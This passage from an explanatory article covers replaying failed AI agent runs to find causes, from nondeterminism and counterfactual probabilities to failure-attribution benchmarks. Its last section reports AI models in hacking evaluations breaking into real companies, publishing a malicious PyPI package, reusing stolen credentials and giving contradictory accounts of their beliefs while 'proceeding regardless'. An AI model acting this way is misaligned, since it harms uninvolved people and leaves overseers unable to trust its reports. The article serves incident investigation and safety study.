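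*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics chips also change the output. It found that models that write reasoning traces are especially sensitive, because a small rounding difference early in the trace can grow into a different chain of thought. Most agents that handle payments would reason before they act, so investigators should expect this sensitivity.

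Thinking Machines also rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affects the order of additions, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. The new method is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, it increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, though the company had not fully optimised the software. A provider that does not use such a method would have to log the batch conditions of every request, since customers cannot observe those conditions.

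Shah therefore measures how closely a replay matches the original run when the model is on somebody else's servers, instead of assuming that it matches. The tool reports the action-match rate, which is the share of decisions for which the unchanged replay picks the recorded action. A model does replay exactly if it runs locally, handles one request at a time and uses a fixed random seed, the number from which a program generates a series of random numbers. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) warns that sending the same seed to a remote service does not guarantee an exact replay. The settings that the scaffold requested may also differ from those it actually sent.

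### Restoring the world around the model

Replaying the payment case on the live banking system could pay the fraudster a second time. Shah doesn't cover tools with real side effects, and the demonstrations use mock tools. Investigators of a real incident have to supply the tools' responses from the record or restore a copy of the systems that produced them.

Chawla and Koul (2026) take the first approach in *Chronicle*. Their software records every exchange between an agent's ordinary code and anything unpredictable, such as the model or a tool that reads changing data. In a replay, the investigator chooses which exchanges to take from the record and which to run live. To examine the disabled account check, for example, the investigator could feed in the recorded payment request and run the check live with the list switched on, without calling the model. On six recorded failures with simulated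 model responses, recording added 23 microseconds per exchange, and full replays gave identical results 20 times in a row. Chawla and Koul then planted faults in the tools' safeguards. Their partly live replays caught every fault that let the recorded unsafe action through, while replays that took everything from the record caught none, because recorded results don't reflect changes to the code.

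Recorded responses cover only the requests the agent made in the original run. If the replay uses an honest email, the agent might look up the supplier's telephone number, which it never did originally. *Replayable Financial Agents* therefore calls for an explicit rule for requests that match nothing in the record. A snapshot works better for new requests because it is a copy of the files and databases, which working tools can use to answer them. Investigators must restore the snapshot before every replay. Otherwise, in the payment case, the payment from the first replay would still be in the database, and the payment from the second would be rejected as a duplicate.

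The snapshot and the agent's history must also come from the same moment. *AgentRewind* (2026), a system that lets agents return to an earlier point in a task, restores both to the same checkpoint, and its experiments start both conditions from identical copies. The order of events also matters when several agents work together. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) records the order separately from the dependencies between events, because the same dependencies may allow several orders. In the batch agent case, the order in which the requests reached the bank determined which one was the cause.

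Even a snapshot that looks perfect can be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states in a test environment whose tools fail at random, then continued from each using a fixed program instead of a model. Although the snapshots were byte-for-byte identical, the continuation differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the program's position in its series of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, every replay matched the original run.

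Investigators could easily have missed the problem. Five copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with each other in all 24 states, although many differed from the original run. The final score was also the same every time. Agreement among replays is therefore weak evidence that they are accurate. An unchanged replay has to match the original run at each step as well as at the end.

It is harder to decide how strictly to compare a replay with the original. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 replays matched the originals in their printed output, database changes and test results. Resetting the random number generator before each interaction raised this to 68. In 25 of the 29 mismatches under the declared settings, the first difference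 was in text about when a login credential expired. For 24 of these, the final databases and test results still matched, so a strict comparison of text would have rejected replays that reached the same end state. But these replays executed fixed code, whereas a live agent reads the text and might act on the difference.

Their study also contains the opposite error. One replay passed every check, yet it had issued 20 different login credentials where the original log showed only one. Liu and Lu then added a program that logged out and tried to use the first credential again. The credential worked in this replay but failed in the one with the reset generator, where all the credentials were the same and logging out had cancelled them all. So whether a restored state is good enough depends on what the agent does next, which investigators do not know before they run the agent.

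Pakhomov and Nijkamp want every causal claim based on a replay to include a measured rate of agreement between restored and original runs. None of the replay methods they examined, including Causal Agent Replay and *CausalFlow*, reports this rate. Until these rates are available, even a result reported with high confidence may partly reflect errors in restoring the run.

### How often would it fail, and would this run have failed?

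Suppose the restoration is accurate, and the agent pays the fraudster in 60% of replays with the false email and in 30% with an honest one. These figures measure how much the false email raises the risk of payment from that state, but not whether an honest email would have prevented the payment in the original run. A developer who wants to make the agent safer mainly needs to know the change in risk, but a court or an insurer may need to know what would have happened in that run.

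*Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) illustrates the difference with medicine. A trial can show how many patients recover with and without a treatment, but not how many of those who recovered with it would have failed to recover without it, because nobody can treat and not treat the same patient. Replays have a similar limit if each one makes new random draws. The same agent can receive both emails, but each replay resembles a new patient with the same medical history.

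Pearl answers questions about a particular case in three stages:

1. **Abduction.** Use what happened to update the probabilities of the possible contexts. In symbols, P(u) becomes P(u | e), where u is the context and e the evidence.
2. **Action.** Intervene on the suspected cause.
3. **Prediction.** Work out the outcome in the changed model with the updated probabilities.

Ordinary replays carry out the last two stages but only part of the first. They keep the recorded inputs but make new random draws, ignoring what the failure reveals about the original ones. The agent paid after reading the false email, so the original draws must have been among those that lead it to pay when it reads that email.

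Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study a quantity that takes this into account. The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the suspected cause, given that both did occur:

PN = P(Y would be false if X were false | X and Y are both true)

Replays with new random draws cannot show how likely it is that the original run would still have ended in a loss if the email had been honest. Suppose there are 100 equally likely sets of draws, and the false email leads to a loss on 60 of them and the honest email on 30. (An honest email could still lead to a loss if, say, the fraudster had also put the account number on a forged invoice.) The original run used one of the 60, so the answer depends on how many of those 60 are also among the 30. Replays cannot measure that overlap, because each set of draws is used with only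 one of the two emails.

If all 30 are among the 60, half of the 60 would have ended in a loss anyway, so PN is 0.5. The 30 could instead all lie among the 40 sets on which the false email causes no loss. In that case, an honest email would have prevented every one of the 60 losses, and PN is 1. Tian and Pearl give the general range, where p₁ is the failure rate with the cause and p₀ the rate without it:

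max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

With p₁ = 0.6 and p₀ = 0.3, the lower limit is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and the upper limit is 0.6/0.6 = 1. Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can narrow the range without further data or assumptions.

The formula assumes exogeneity, meaning that no hidden factor influences both the cause and the outcome. Data from ordinary runs would violate this assumption if a fraudster knew when the account check was off and sent the email then. Replays avoid this problem if they hold the check's setting fixed and vary only random draws that the fraudster could not have known. The replays must also fail at the same rates as the original system would have, and they might not if the model version has changed.

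PN is exactly 0.5 if we also assume monotonicity, meaning that the false email never prevents a loss that would have happened with an honest one. This assumption is doubtful because a message about new bank details is a familiar sign of fraud. On some draws, it might lead the agent to check with the supplier when it would otherwise have paid the forged invoice.

Courts have often treated a cause as responsible if it more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl show that this rule is conservative. Without confounding, PN is at least 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the ratio of the two risks, so a ratio above 2 means the cause was more likely than not necessary for the failure. The ratio here is exactly 2, which just fails the test, although PN could be as high as 1. With 100 replays of each kind, the 95% intervals run from about 50% to 69% for the false email and from 22% to 40% for the honest one. Using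 the low end of the first interval and the high end of the second reduces the lower limit on PN from 0.5 to about 0.2.

Investigators can narrow the range by recording more. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives tighter limits from additional measured variables, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) does so from partial knowledge of the causal structure. Suppose that in half of the replays the agent looks up the supplier's past payments before it opens the email. With the lookup, it pays the fraudster 20% of the time when the email is false and never when it is honest. Without the lookup, it always pays when the email is false and pays 60% of the time when it is honest. The averages are still 60% and 30%, but the formula now gives an exact PN, which is 1 if the original run included the lookup and 0.4 if it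 did not. A log entry showing whether the agent did the lookup would settle which figure applies, even though the step seems harmless.

Logs of ordinary runs can help too. Tian and Pearl describe a hypothetical drug trial in which 1.6% of patients die with the drug and 1.4% without it, which by itself suggests that the drug was rarely to blame. Outside the trial, where half the patients choose the drug, 0.2% of users and 2.8% of non-users die. The trial implies that 1.4% of the whole population would die if nobody took the drug. Non-users are half the population, so their deaths account for all of that 1.4%. No user would therefore have died without the drug, and PN is 1. An agent's developer might similarly combine replays with logs of how earlier runs handled real and false emails.

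PN is still the probability that a cause passes the but-for test, and Tian and Pearl warn that it is too crude for processes with several stages. In the batch agent case, the money is lost with either email, so PN is 0 for the email that actually led to the payment. To apply Halpern's modified definition, a replay has to make the batch payment fail, as it did in the original run. Investigators could do this by blocking that payment and returning the bank's recorded rejection whenever the batch agent asks to pay.

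### What recorded random draws add

If the record contains the original draws, investigators don't have to estimate them. They can change the email, reuse the same draws and get a single answer instead of a range.

Saving the seed alone is not enough, because a change in the length of the text shifts the random draws to different positions, as Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*. Their method saves the state of the random number generator at every token. Each state takes only a few whole numbers, 16 in one common software library, whereas saving the draws would take one number for each token in the vocabulary. Mahale's proposal to derive each draw from the run, step and repetition would also prevent a longer message at one step from shifting the draws at the next.

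Chatzi and colleagues had a model write a story about a "Captain Lyra", then changed the name to "Maeve" and had the model generate the story again. With new random draws, the story diverged from the original after a few tokens. With the original draws, it stayed the same for longer, but the captain still ended up with a lost lover instead of an empty promise of gold. Across 4,000 outputs from two models, reusing the draws kept the text closer to the original. It is still risky to assume that a detail is irrelevant, because even a different name changed the model's probabilities enough to alter the plot.

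The answer also depends on how the sampler turns draws into tokens. Suppose the agent's decision is one draw, a number U between 0 and 1, and its only options are to pay the fraudster or to query the details. The probability of paying is 0.6 with the false email and 0.3 with the honest one. A fixed-order sampler always lists "pay" first, so the agent pays if U is below 0.6 with the false email and below 0.3 with the honest one. A sorting sampler lists the likelier option first. With the false email, the agent still pays if U is below 0.6, but with the honest email "query" comes first, so the agent pays only if U is above 0.7.

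Suppose the recorded value of U is 0.2. With the fixed-order sampler, the agent would have paid even if the email had been honest, so the email is not a but-for cause, whereas an honest email would have prevented the payment with the sorting sampler. Both samplers produce the same failure rates of 60% and 30%, so they can't be distinguished by replaying the run with new draws, however many times this is done. Over all possible draws, PN is 0.5 for the fixed-order sampler and 1 for the sorting sampler, which are the two ends of Tian and Pearl's range.

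Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, demonstrate the same problem with four possible outcomes. Swapping the order of two outcomes that did not occur changes what would have happened after an intervention. They propose a sampler that rules out some of the odder answers. It draws a random number g for each option from the Gumbel distribution and chooses the option with the largest value of log(probability) + g. This selects each option with exactly its assigned probability. If we change the input but keep every g, another option can replace the original choice only if its probability has risen relative to that of the original choice. Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability. For example, if the sampler chose A when A had a probability of 0.6 and B had 0.4, it must choose A again if the probabilities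 become 0.7 and 0.3.

With two options, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity, so a Gumbel-max sampler would give a PN of 0.5 in the example. The true PN could differ for an agent that used another sampler. Chatzi and colleagues cite Haugh and Singal's argument that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application, and that it can permit some of the results it was meant to exclude. Two common settings that restrict sampling to the most likely tokens also remove the guarantee of stability, although reusing the random draws still kept the text closer to the original in the experiments.

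*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the Gumbel method always raises the probability of the token that actually occurred. This is reasonable while the new text closely follows the original, but long texts can diverge. Once they do, the fortieth token of the new text may belong to a different part of the sentence, and there is no obvious reason to favour the original fortieth token there.

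If nobody saved the random draws, investigators can infer draws that would have produced the observed text, as *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) does. This is Pearl's first stage, but many sets of draws fit the same text, so the result is again a probability. The method also assumes a Gumbel-max sampler, though the agent may have used a different one.

Oberst and Sontag wrote about patients, for whom nobody can inspect the mechanism that turns chance into an outcome. A language model's sampler, however, is software, and its developer can keep a copy. With the code, the random draws and sufficiently exact arithmetic, the developer can determine whether the run would have gone differently. That answer may still deserve limited weight, because it can depend on the order in which the sampler lists options. Two companies could run the same model on the same email and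 lose the same money, yet the email could be a but-for cause of the loss at only one of them. When the answer changes with the sampler, an incident report should give the failure rates and the range for PN as well as the single verdict.

### When replay is impossible

Outsiders usually have no copy of a commercial model to run, so they depend on the developer's servers, where exact replay may not be available. Pakhomov and Nijkamp could not achieve it on the one hosted service they tried. Once the developer withdraws the version used in the failed run, outsiders can no longer measure even its failure rates. They can run its successor instead, which is Shah's model-swap intervention, but the result describes the successor.

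The rest of the system can change just as quickly. Ezell and colleagues describe how, in May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged genocide in unrelated conversations. Replaying those conversations with a corrected prompt would not have reproduced the failure. Investigators therefore need access to the system as it was when it failed, so the developer has to preserve it before anyone repairs the fault.

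Live websites change as well, and a saved copy of the pages the agent visited does not include those it might have visited instead. Login credentials and one-time codes expire, so a replay may need a simulated clock set to the original time. Companies may also have deleted old customer data. If a person approved a step in the original run, a snapshot cannot recreate their state of mind when they did so.

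Investigators can still run some tests after the model is lost. If they have the recorded payment request and a working copy of the check, they can find out whether the check would have blocked the request. They can also test whether the payment tool would have sent money without the approver's consent. The equation S = (A and P and H) can therefore remain testable, but A = E cannot, because testing it requires giving an honest email to the same model that read the false one.

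## Which step is the cause when changing any of several would have prevented the failure?

Investigators who replay a failed run from each step will often find several steps where a different decision would have prevented the harm. All of them are causes under the but-for test. Developers who want to repair the agent usually look for one step, and almost all research on automated failure attribution, which uses software to look for the faulty step, also aims to identify just one. Researchers have proposed at least three rules for choosing that step, and each rule selects a different step in the payment case.

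### Three rules applied to the payment case

The invoice agent's run without the batch agent can be divided into the five steps below. Suppose investigators replay the run 100 times from each step, letting the agent make that decision and all later ones again. They keep the approver's recorded consent, so any payment the agent submits to the fraudster's account goes through.

| Step | What the agent did | Replays from here that lose the money | Rule that selects this step |
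|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the email | 35% | None |
| 2 | Chose the account number in the email | 30% | Earliest error |
| 3 | Skipped verification with the supplier | 60% | Point of commitment |
| 4 | Submitted the payment, which executed after approval | 100% | Inevitable failure |
| 5 | Confirmed the payment | 100% | None |

The earliest-error rule is the most widely used. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls a mistake decisive if replacing it with a correct action would turn the failure into a success, and chooses the earliest if several qualify. Under this rule the cause is step 2, because reading the email was part of the agent's job and not a mistake. *HPFA* (2026), a method for finding errors in a model's reasoning, justifies choosing the earliest step by treating later repairable steps as consequences of it. That doesn't fit step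 3 very well, because the agent could have verified the account number whichever one it had chosen.

The earliest-error rule also depends on what counts as a correction. *HPFA*'s formal definition requires only that some replacement for the step could lead to success. Step 1 would then qualify, since the agent could have looked up the account in the supplier database instead of opening the email. The definition by Zhang and colleagues assumes that the actions after the correction are adjusted to be correct too. Read literally, this makes even a harmless early slip, such as a misspelt name in the agent's notes, decisive, because flawless work afterwards would have prevented the loss. In practice, the people who applied the definition looked for the most serious mistakes, a judgement that isn't part of the formula.

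Shah uses the point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step at which deciding again makes a detectable difference to the outcome. The original run lost the money. When the agent decides again at step 3, it loses the money in only 60% of replays, but deciding again at step 4 changes nothing, so the rule selects step 3. Investigators can apply this rule without a standard of correct behaviour, but the answer can depend on how many replays they run. If the agent had a 1% chance of dropping the payment at step 4, 100 replays would usually be too few to establish this, while 10,000 would be enough and would change the answer to step 4.

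The inevitable-failure rule, from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), selects the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. The approver could still have refused after step 3, so the loss became inevitable only at step 4. If a later component is supposed to catch an earlier mistake but misses it, the paper attributes the failure to the step where it was missed. For example, if one agent invents a fact and a verifier overlooks it, the cause is the verifier's step.

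The replays from step 4 all lose the money only because the investigators kept the approver's consent fixed, since software cannot redraw a person's decision. If they could have redrawn that decision too, and the approver refused one time in five, 80% of the replays from step 4 would have lost the money. The point-of-commitment rule would then also select step 4. The step the rule selects therefore depends on which decisions the replay can redraw.

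"Feasible" also needs interpreting. A language model gives almost every action some small probability, so if every possible action counts as feasible, few failures are inevitable until the damage is physically or legally irreversible. If the bank could have recalled the payment within an hour, the loss was not inevitable at step 4 either. To apply this rule, investigators need to know what everyone else could still have done, which depends on facts such as the approver's powers and the bank's deadline for recalls.

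The rules for choosing a step serve different purposes. A developer who wants the agent to stop trusting emailed account numbers should look at step 2. Step 3 is the last point where making the agent reconsider would have helped, and step 4 is where the last safeguard failed. An incident report that names one step should therefore state the rule used to choose it, and preferably give the failure rates for all the steps.

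None of these rules works when a backup would have caused the same failure. The batch agent would have paid the fraudster if the invoice agent had not, so the invoice agent's run has no decisive mistake and no point of commitment. Unless the invoice agent could have raised an alarm, the loss was inevitable from the start, and the inevitable-failure rule selects step 1 only because it comes first. For failures that no single correction can reverse, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the earliest-error rule by choosing the correction that reduces the failure most, but here no correction reduces it at all. Before applying any of these rules, investigators would have to hold fixed the fact that the batch agent's payment was rejected.

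### Why the largest effect does not locate the cause

Choosing the step where deciding again prevents the most losses may not identify the cause, because a step can score high without doing any harm by itself. In the table, step 2 has the largest reduction, at 70 percentage points, but step 1 comes close with 65, although it involves reading an email, which is harmless by itself.

Step 1 has a large effect because replaying from it also resamples the later decisions. Suppose that the agent always opens the email, chooses the false account half the time and, once it has chosen that account, skips verification 60% of the time. The agent would then lose the money in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of replays from step 2. The rate should be the same for replays from step 1, since the agent always opens the email, and 35 losses in 100 replays could easily occur by chance at a 30% rate. Shah introduced the point-of-commitment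 rule to address this problem.

The figure for step 2 is inflated in the same way, because it includes the effect of a second chance to verify the account. If the agent had skipped verification every time, as it did in the original run, deciding again at step 2 would have prevented only half of the losses.

Each percentage is the risk of a loss just before the agent made that decision, so comparing neighbouring rows shows how much each decision changed the risk. Choosing the false account raised it from 30% to 60%, and skipping verification raised it from 60% to 100%. Reading the email made no detectable difference. By this measure, skipping verification was the agent's most harmful decision, although replays from that step prevent fewer losses than replays from either of the two before it. The comparison requires replays from every step.

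### How well can software find the step from logs?

Replaying every step is expensive and often impossible, so most research tests whether a language model can find the faulty step by reading the log. Zhang and colleagues created the first benchmark for this, Who&When, with 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The agents work on questions that often need web research. Of these runs, 126 have at most ten steps and come from teams of agents assembled by an algorithm. The other 58 have up to 130 steps and come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents.

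GPT-4o looked for the mistake by reading the whole log at once, by reading it one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing the half of the log it judged to contain the mistake. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for identifying the exact step was right in 14.2%. On the short logs, a random guess would have found the step 19% of the time, more often than GPT-4o did when it read the whole log at once. On the longest logs, all three methods found the step close to 0% of the time.

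Some of this weakness came from the prompts. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) numbered the steps in the log and reminded the model of the human annotators' instructions. On the long logs, GPT-4o's step accuracy rose from 6% to 24%.

Results improved a great deal in 2026. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) still used GPT-4o but had it work backwards from the wrong answer. The software maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, marks where errors entered, spread or were corrected, and looks for loops in which the agents made no progress. It then prompts GPT-4o to pick, from the log and without a replay, which of at most four candidate steps would have prevented the failure if repaired. This method found the exact step in 50.0% of the short logs and 32.8% of the long ones.

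Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* that newer models do about as well with a plain prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step accuracy on the short logs and Claude Opus 4.8 on the long ones. The percentages for the long logs imply a test set of only 28, of which Opus 4.8 got 11 right, so the 95% interval for its accuracy is about 24% to 58%.

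A different dataset gave a higher figure. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a small model on labelled failures and tested it on TracerTraj, a collection of coding, mathematics and general agent tasks. When prompted on the same test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 32.7% of the faulty steps.

| Study | Test | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When, average of short and long logs | GPT-4o, one step at a time | 14.2% |
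| Liao and colleagues, 2026 | Who&When, short logs | GPT-4o with error tracing | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues, 2026 | Who&When, long logs | GPT-4o with error tracing | 32.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | Who&When, short logs | GPT-5.6 Terra, plain prompt | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | Who&When, long logs | Claude Opus 4.8, plain prompt | 39.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues, 2026 | TracerTraj | Trained model | 63.3% |

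The models' internal activations may contain information about the faulty step that is missing from their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of small models. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier identified the faulty step in 47.6% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were correct for at most 14.3%. But the classifier learned from labelled runs, so part of its accuracy may come from patterns in where annotators place errors.

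This is a serious problem in benchmarks with planted errors. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its developers planted an error in a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, as *ReCast* (2026) describes. The planted error is therefore known to be a but-for cause. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) showed that a planted error can be recognised without understanding the run. A simple word-based classifier, trained to score each step without seeing the others, found every planted error in runs of one text-game agent, while GPT-4.1 found 58.8% with the whole log. In nearly all of those runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped at that step, a side effect of how the developers had planted the error. Models trained on these labels scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added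 plausible reasoning to the later steps.

On a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures, a similar word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 50.3% of the errors. The classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Investigators face natural failures, so they should give little weight to a tool's score on planted errors. Even the best results on natural failures are too low for anyone to accept a tool's answer without further evidence, though a tool could suggest which steps to replay first.

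### How much do fuller records help?

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not the full input it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of these cases, developers could not reliably identify the faulty step from such a log. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, with 220 failures from three agent systems, including Magentic-One and a single agent that repairs software. Its records include each component's full input, the results of its tool calls, and metadata (the task instruction, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code).

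They then removed parts of the record and measured how well GPT-4o could still find the fault. The model had the correct answer to the task and could look up individual steps as needed.

| Records available | Responsible agent found | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

With the full record, the model found the exact step 76% more often than with outputs alone. Inputs helped the most, since removing them lowered accuracy by 11 percentage points, compared with seven for the metadata.

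In the payment case, a log of outputs would show the agent copying the false account number into its request, but not whether the supplier's real number was also in its input. If it was, the agent chose the wrong number. If the scaffold had removed it, the agent had only the false one. The metadata matters for step 3, because skipping verification is a clearer mistake if the agent's instructions required it.

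The ability to replay runs added less, raising step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% and accuracy in identifying the responsible agent by less than one percentage point. However, Chen and colleagues corrected a suspected step and checked only whether the agent behaved as expected over the next three steps. They did not check whether the correction made the task succeed, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of the complete replays that the point-of-commitment rule requires.

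In Magentic-One runs, the model located 52% of the faulty steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Errors in an initial plan may become visible only when later steps fail. Companies that delete the oldest part of a long log to save space would therefore lose the part where faults are already hardest to find.

### Is there one right answer?

An accuracy score also depends on who decided which step caused the failure. For Who&When, three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 logs. They were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed these until they agreed. They judged from the logs whether correcting a step would have rescued the run, but did not rerun the agents with the correction to check. A model's score on Who&When therefore measures how well it agrees with the experts' untested judgements.

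Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 of these cases and found the label doubtful in 14. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the doubtful ones. In nine of the doubtful cases, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own plan and mistakes. In five, two agents shared the fault. For example, one agent told another to click a button that did not exist, and the other clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, including some already counted, the researchers saw no clear error at the labelled step. They also edited failed runs and continued them, and found that several different repairs could each make the same task succeed.

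Experts may disagree even more when nobody asks them to reach a consensus. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step that contributed to the failure in 289 logs. They differed in up to about 60% of cases, partly because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept a solution that began with writing code. The paper therefore keeps all the answers and ranks the steps by how many experts marked them.

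They also argue that language models score badly mainly because earlier benchmarks accept only one answer. When they sampled several answers from a model, the answers often matched the views of different experts. That supports their argument, but a model that names more steps also has more chances to match an expert. Xu and Gao show that lenient scoring can be misleading, using a benchmark that asks for all the faulty agents in a conversation. Blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set of agents counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

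Disagreement is more common on some tasks than others. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement between annotators of 0.91 on customer-service tasks averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 on coding tasks averaging 120, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Length probably explains part of the difference. Another likely reason is that the customer-service agents have written rules to follow, which makes mistakes easier to recognise. If so, investigators of a payment agent will agree more often when the company has written down what the agent must verify and kept the version that applied when the failure occurred.

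Sometimes no step by the agent is at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) began with 100 failed runs and removed 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. Investigators can't exclude such cases the way benchmark researchers can, and a tool that must always select a step will wrongly attribute these failures to the agent.

The tool could instead return a group of steps. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to decide how large the group must be to include the step labelled as the cause in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. The guarantee holds only if new failures resemble the labelled ones, and a company that has never lost money to a forged invoice will have few suitable examples. The labels would also still reflect whichever rule the annotators followed.

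## Do a model's written reasons show why it acted?

Once investigators have found the step where an agent went wrong, they may still need to know why the model took it. Suppose that in the payment case, just before skipping verification, the agent had written in its reasoning trace that the supplier had already confirmed the new account. If this mistaken belief led it to skip the call, the company should find out where the belief came from. But the log would look the same if the model was going to skip the call anyway and wrote the sentence to justify skipping it. In that case, correcting the belief would not prevent the next loss.

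A claim about a model's motive is a causal claim, so investigators can test it by changing the supposed reason and seeing whether the action changes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first relied on what its models had written, then ran this kind of test in 2026. It revised its account of three incidents within six weeks.

### The July account

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, describes incidents that Anthropic found by searching 141,006 of its own runs. It did the search after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test. The incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which test how well a model can hack. The model is given a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The instructions said that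 the model had no internet access and set no limits on where it could look, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. An internal research model that could no longer reach its target broke into an unrelated company's system while looking for it. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry where programmers get most Python software, because it had read that the fictional company's staff would install a package of that name. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's systems.

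Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The argument depended on the models' belief that the real systems were simulations, which they had formed, "arguably reasonably", after reading that they had no internet access. The evidence for this belief was mostly the models' reasoning traces. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", and then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.

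A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and recklessness, but did not settle how much the models had known. The full reassessment, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), followed on September 9. Anthropic regretted making strong claims about beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It still called the configuration error the proximate cause, but withdrew the suggestion that an honest mistake explained the rest.

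### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it did

Anthropic showed each tool output from the Mythos 5 run by itself to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs probably real. In its reasoning trace during the run, the model had described about 1% as signs of the real internet and 72% as parts of the simulation, and had not raised the question for the other 27%.

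Part of this gap comes from the design of the test. The copies were asked a question that the original was not, and they had not read that there was no internet access. Such exercises often contain realistic details, as Anthropic had pointed out in July, so a model that relies on its instructions has some reason to take a genuine-looking certificate for a good imitation. The comparison shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the signs, but it can't distinguish bias from reasonable reliance on the instructions.

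Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Around step 70, shortly after the model committed to the malicious package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By step 250, the figure was about 15%. Near step 870, the scaffold compacted the run, replacing the earlier text with a summary to make room in the model's input. The figure then fell to almost zero and stayed there while the model published the package. After a second compaction, near step 1,690, it rose to about 40%. A summary contains no new evidence about the internet, so these changes probably came from what the summaries left out or how they described the earlier work.

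Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question promised that the operators would not see the answer (27% of the time, compared with 13% when asked in the ordinary way). When it conceded a small chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or narrowed its actions in 7%. Anthropic infers that at least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of what the model believed. The model may instead have had no settled belief to report, with each question producing a new answer. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

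Asking the model for its reasons only produces more statements, so Anthropic replayed the run with edited input. It restarted from step 67, when the model was about to commit to the package, and changed the latest tool output to include signs of a real system or of a simulation, such as genuine or fake certificate details. Signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Replays from step 58, when the model was still exploring, gave a similar result. In one replay, the model wrote that the package index looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

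A blunter edit did work. When Anthropic added a line to the tool output stating that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulation, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

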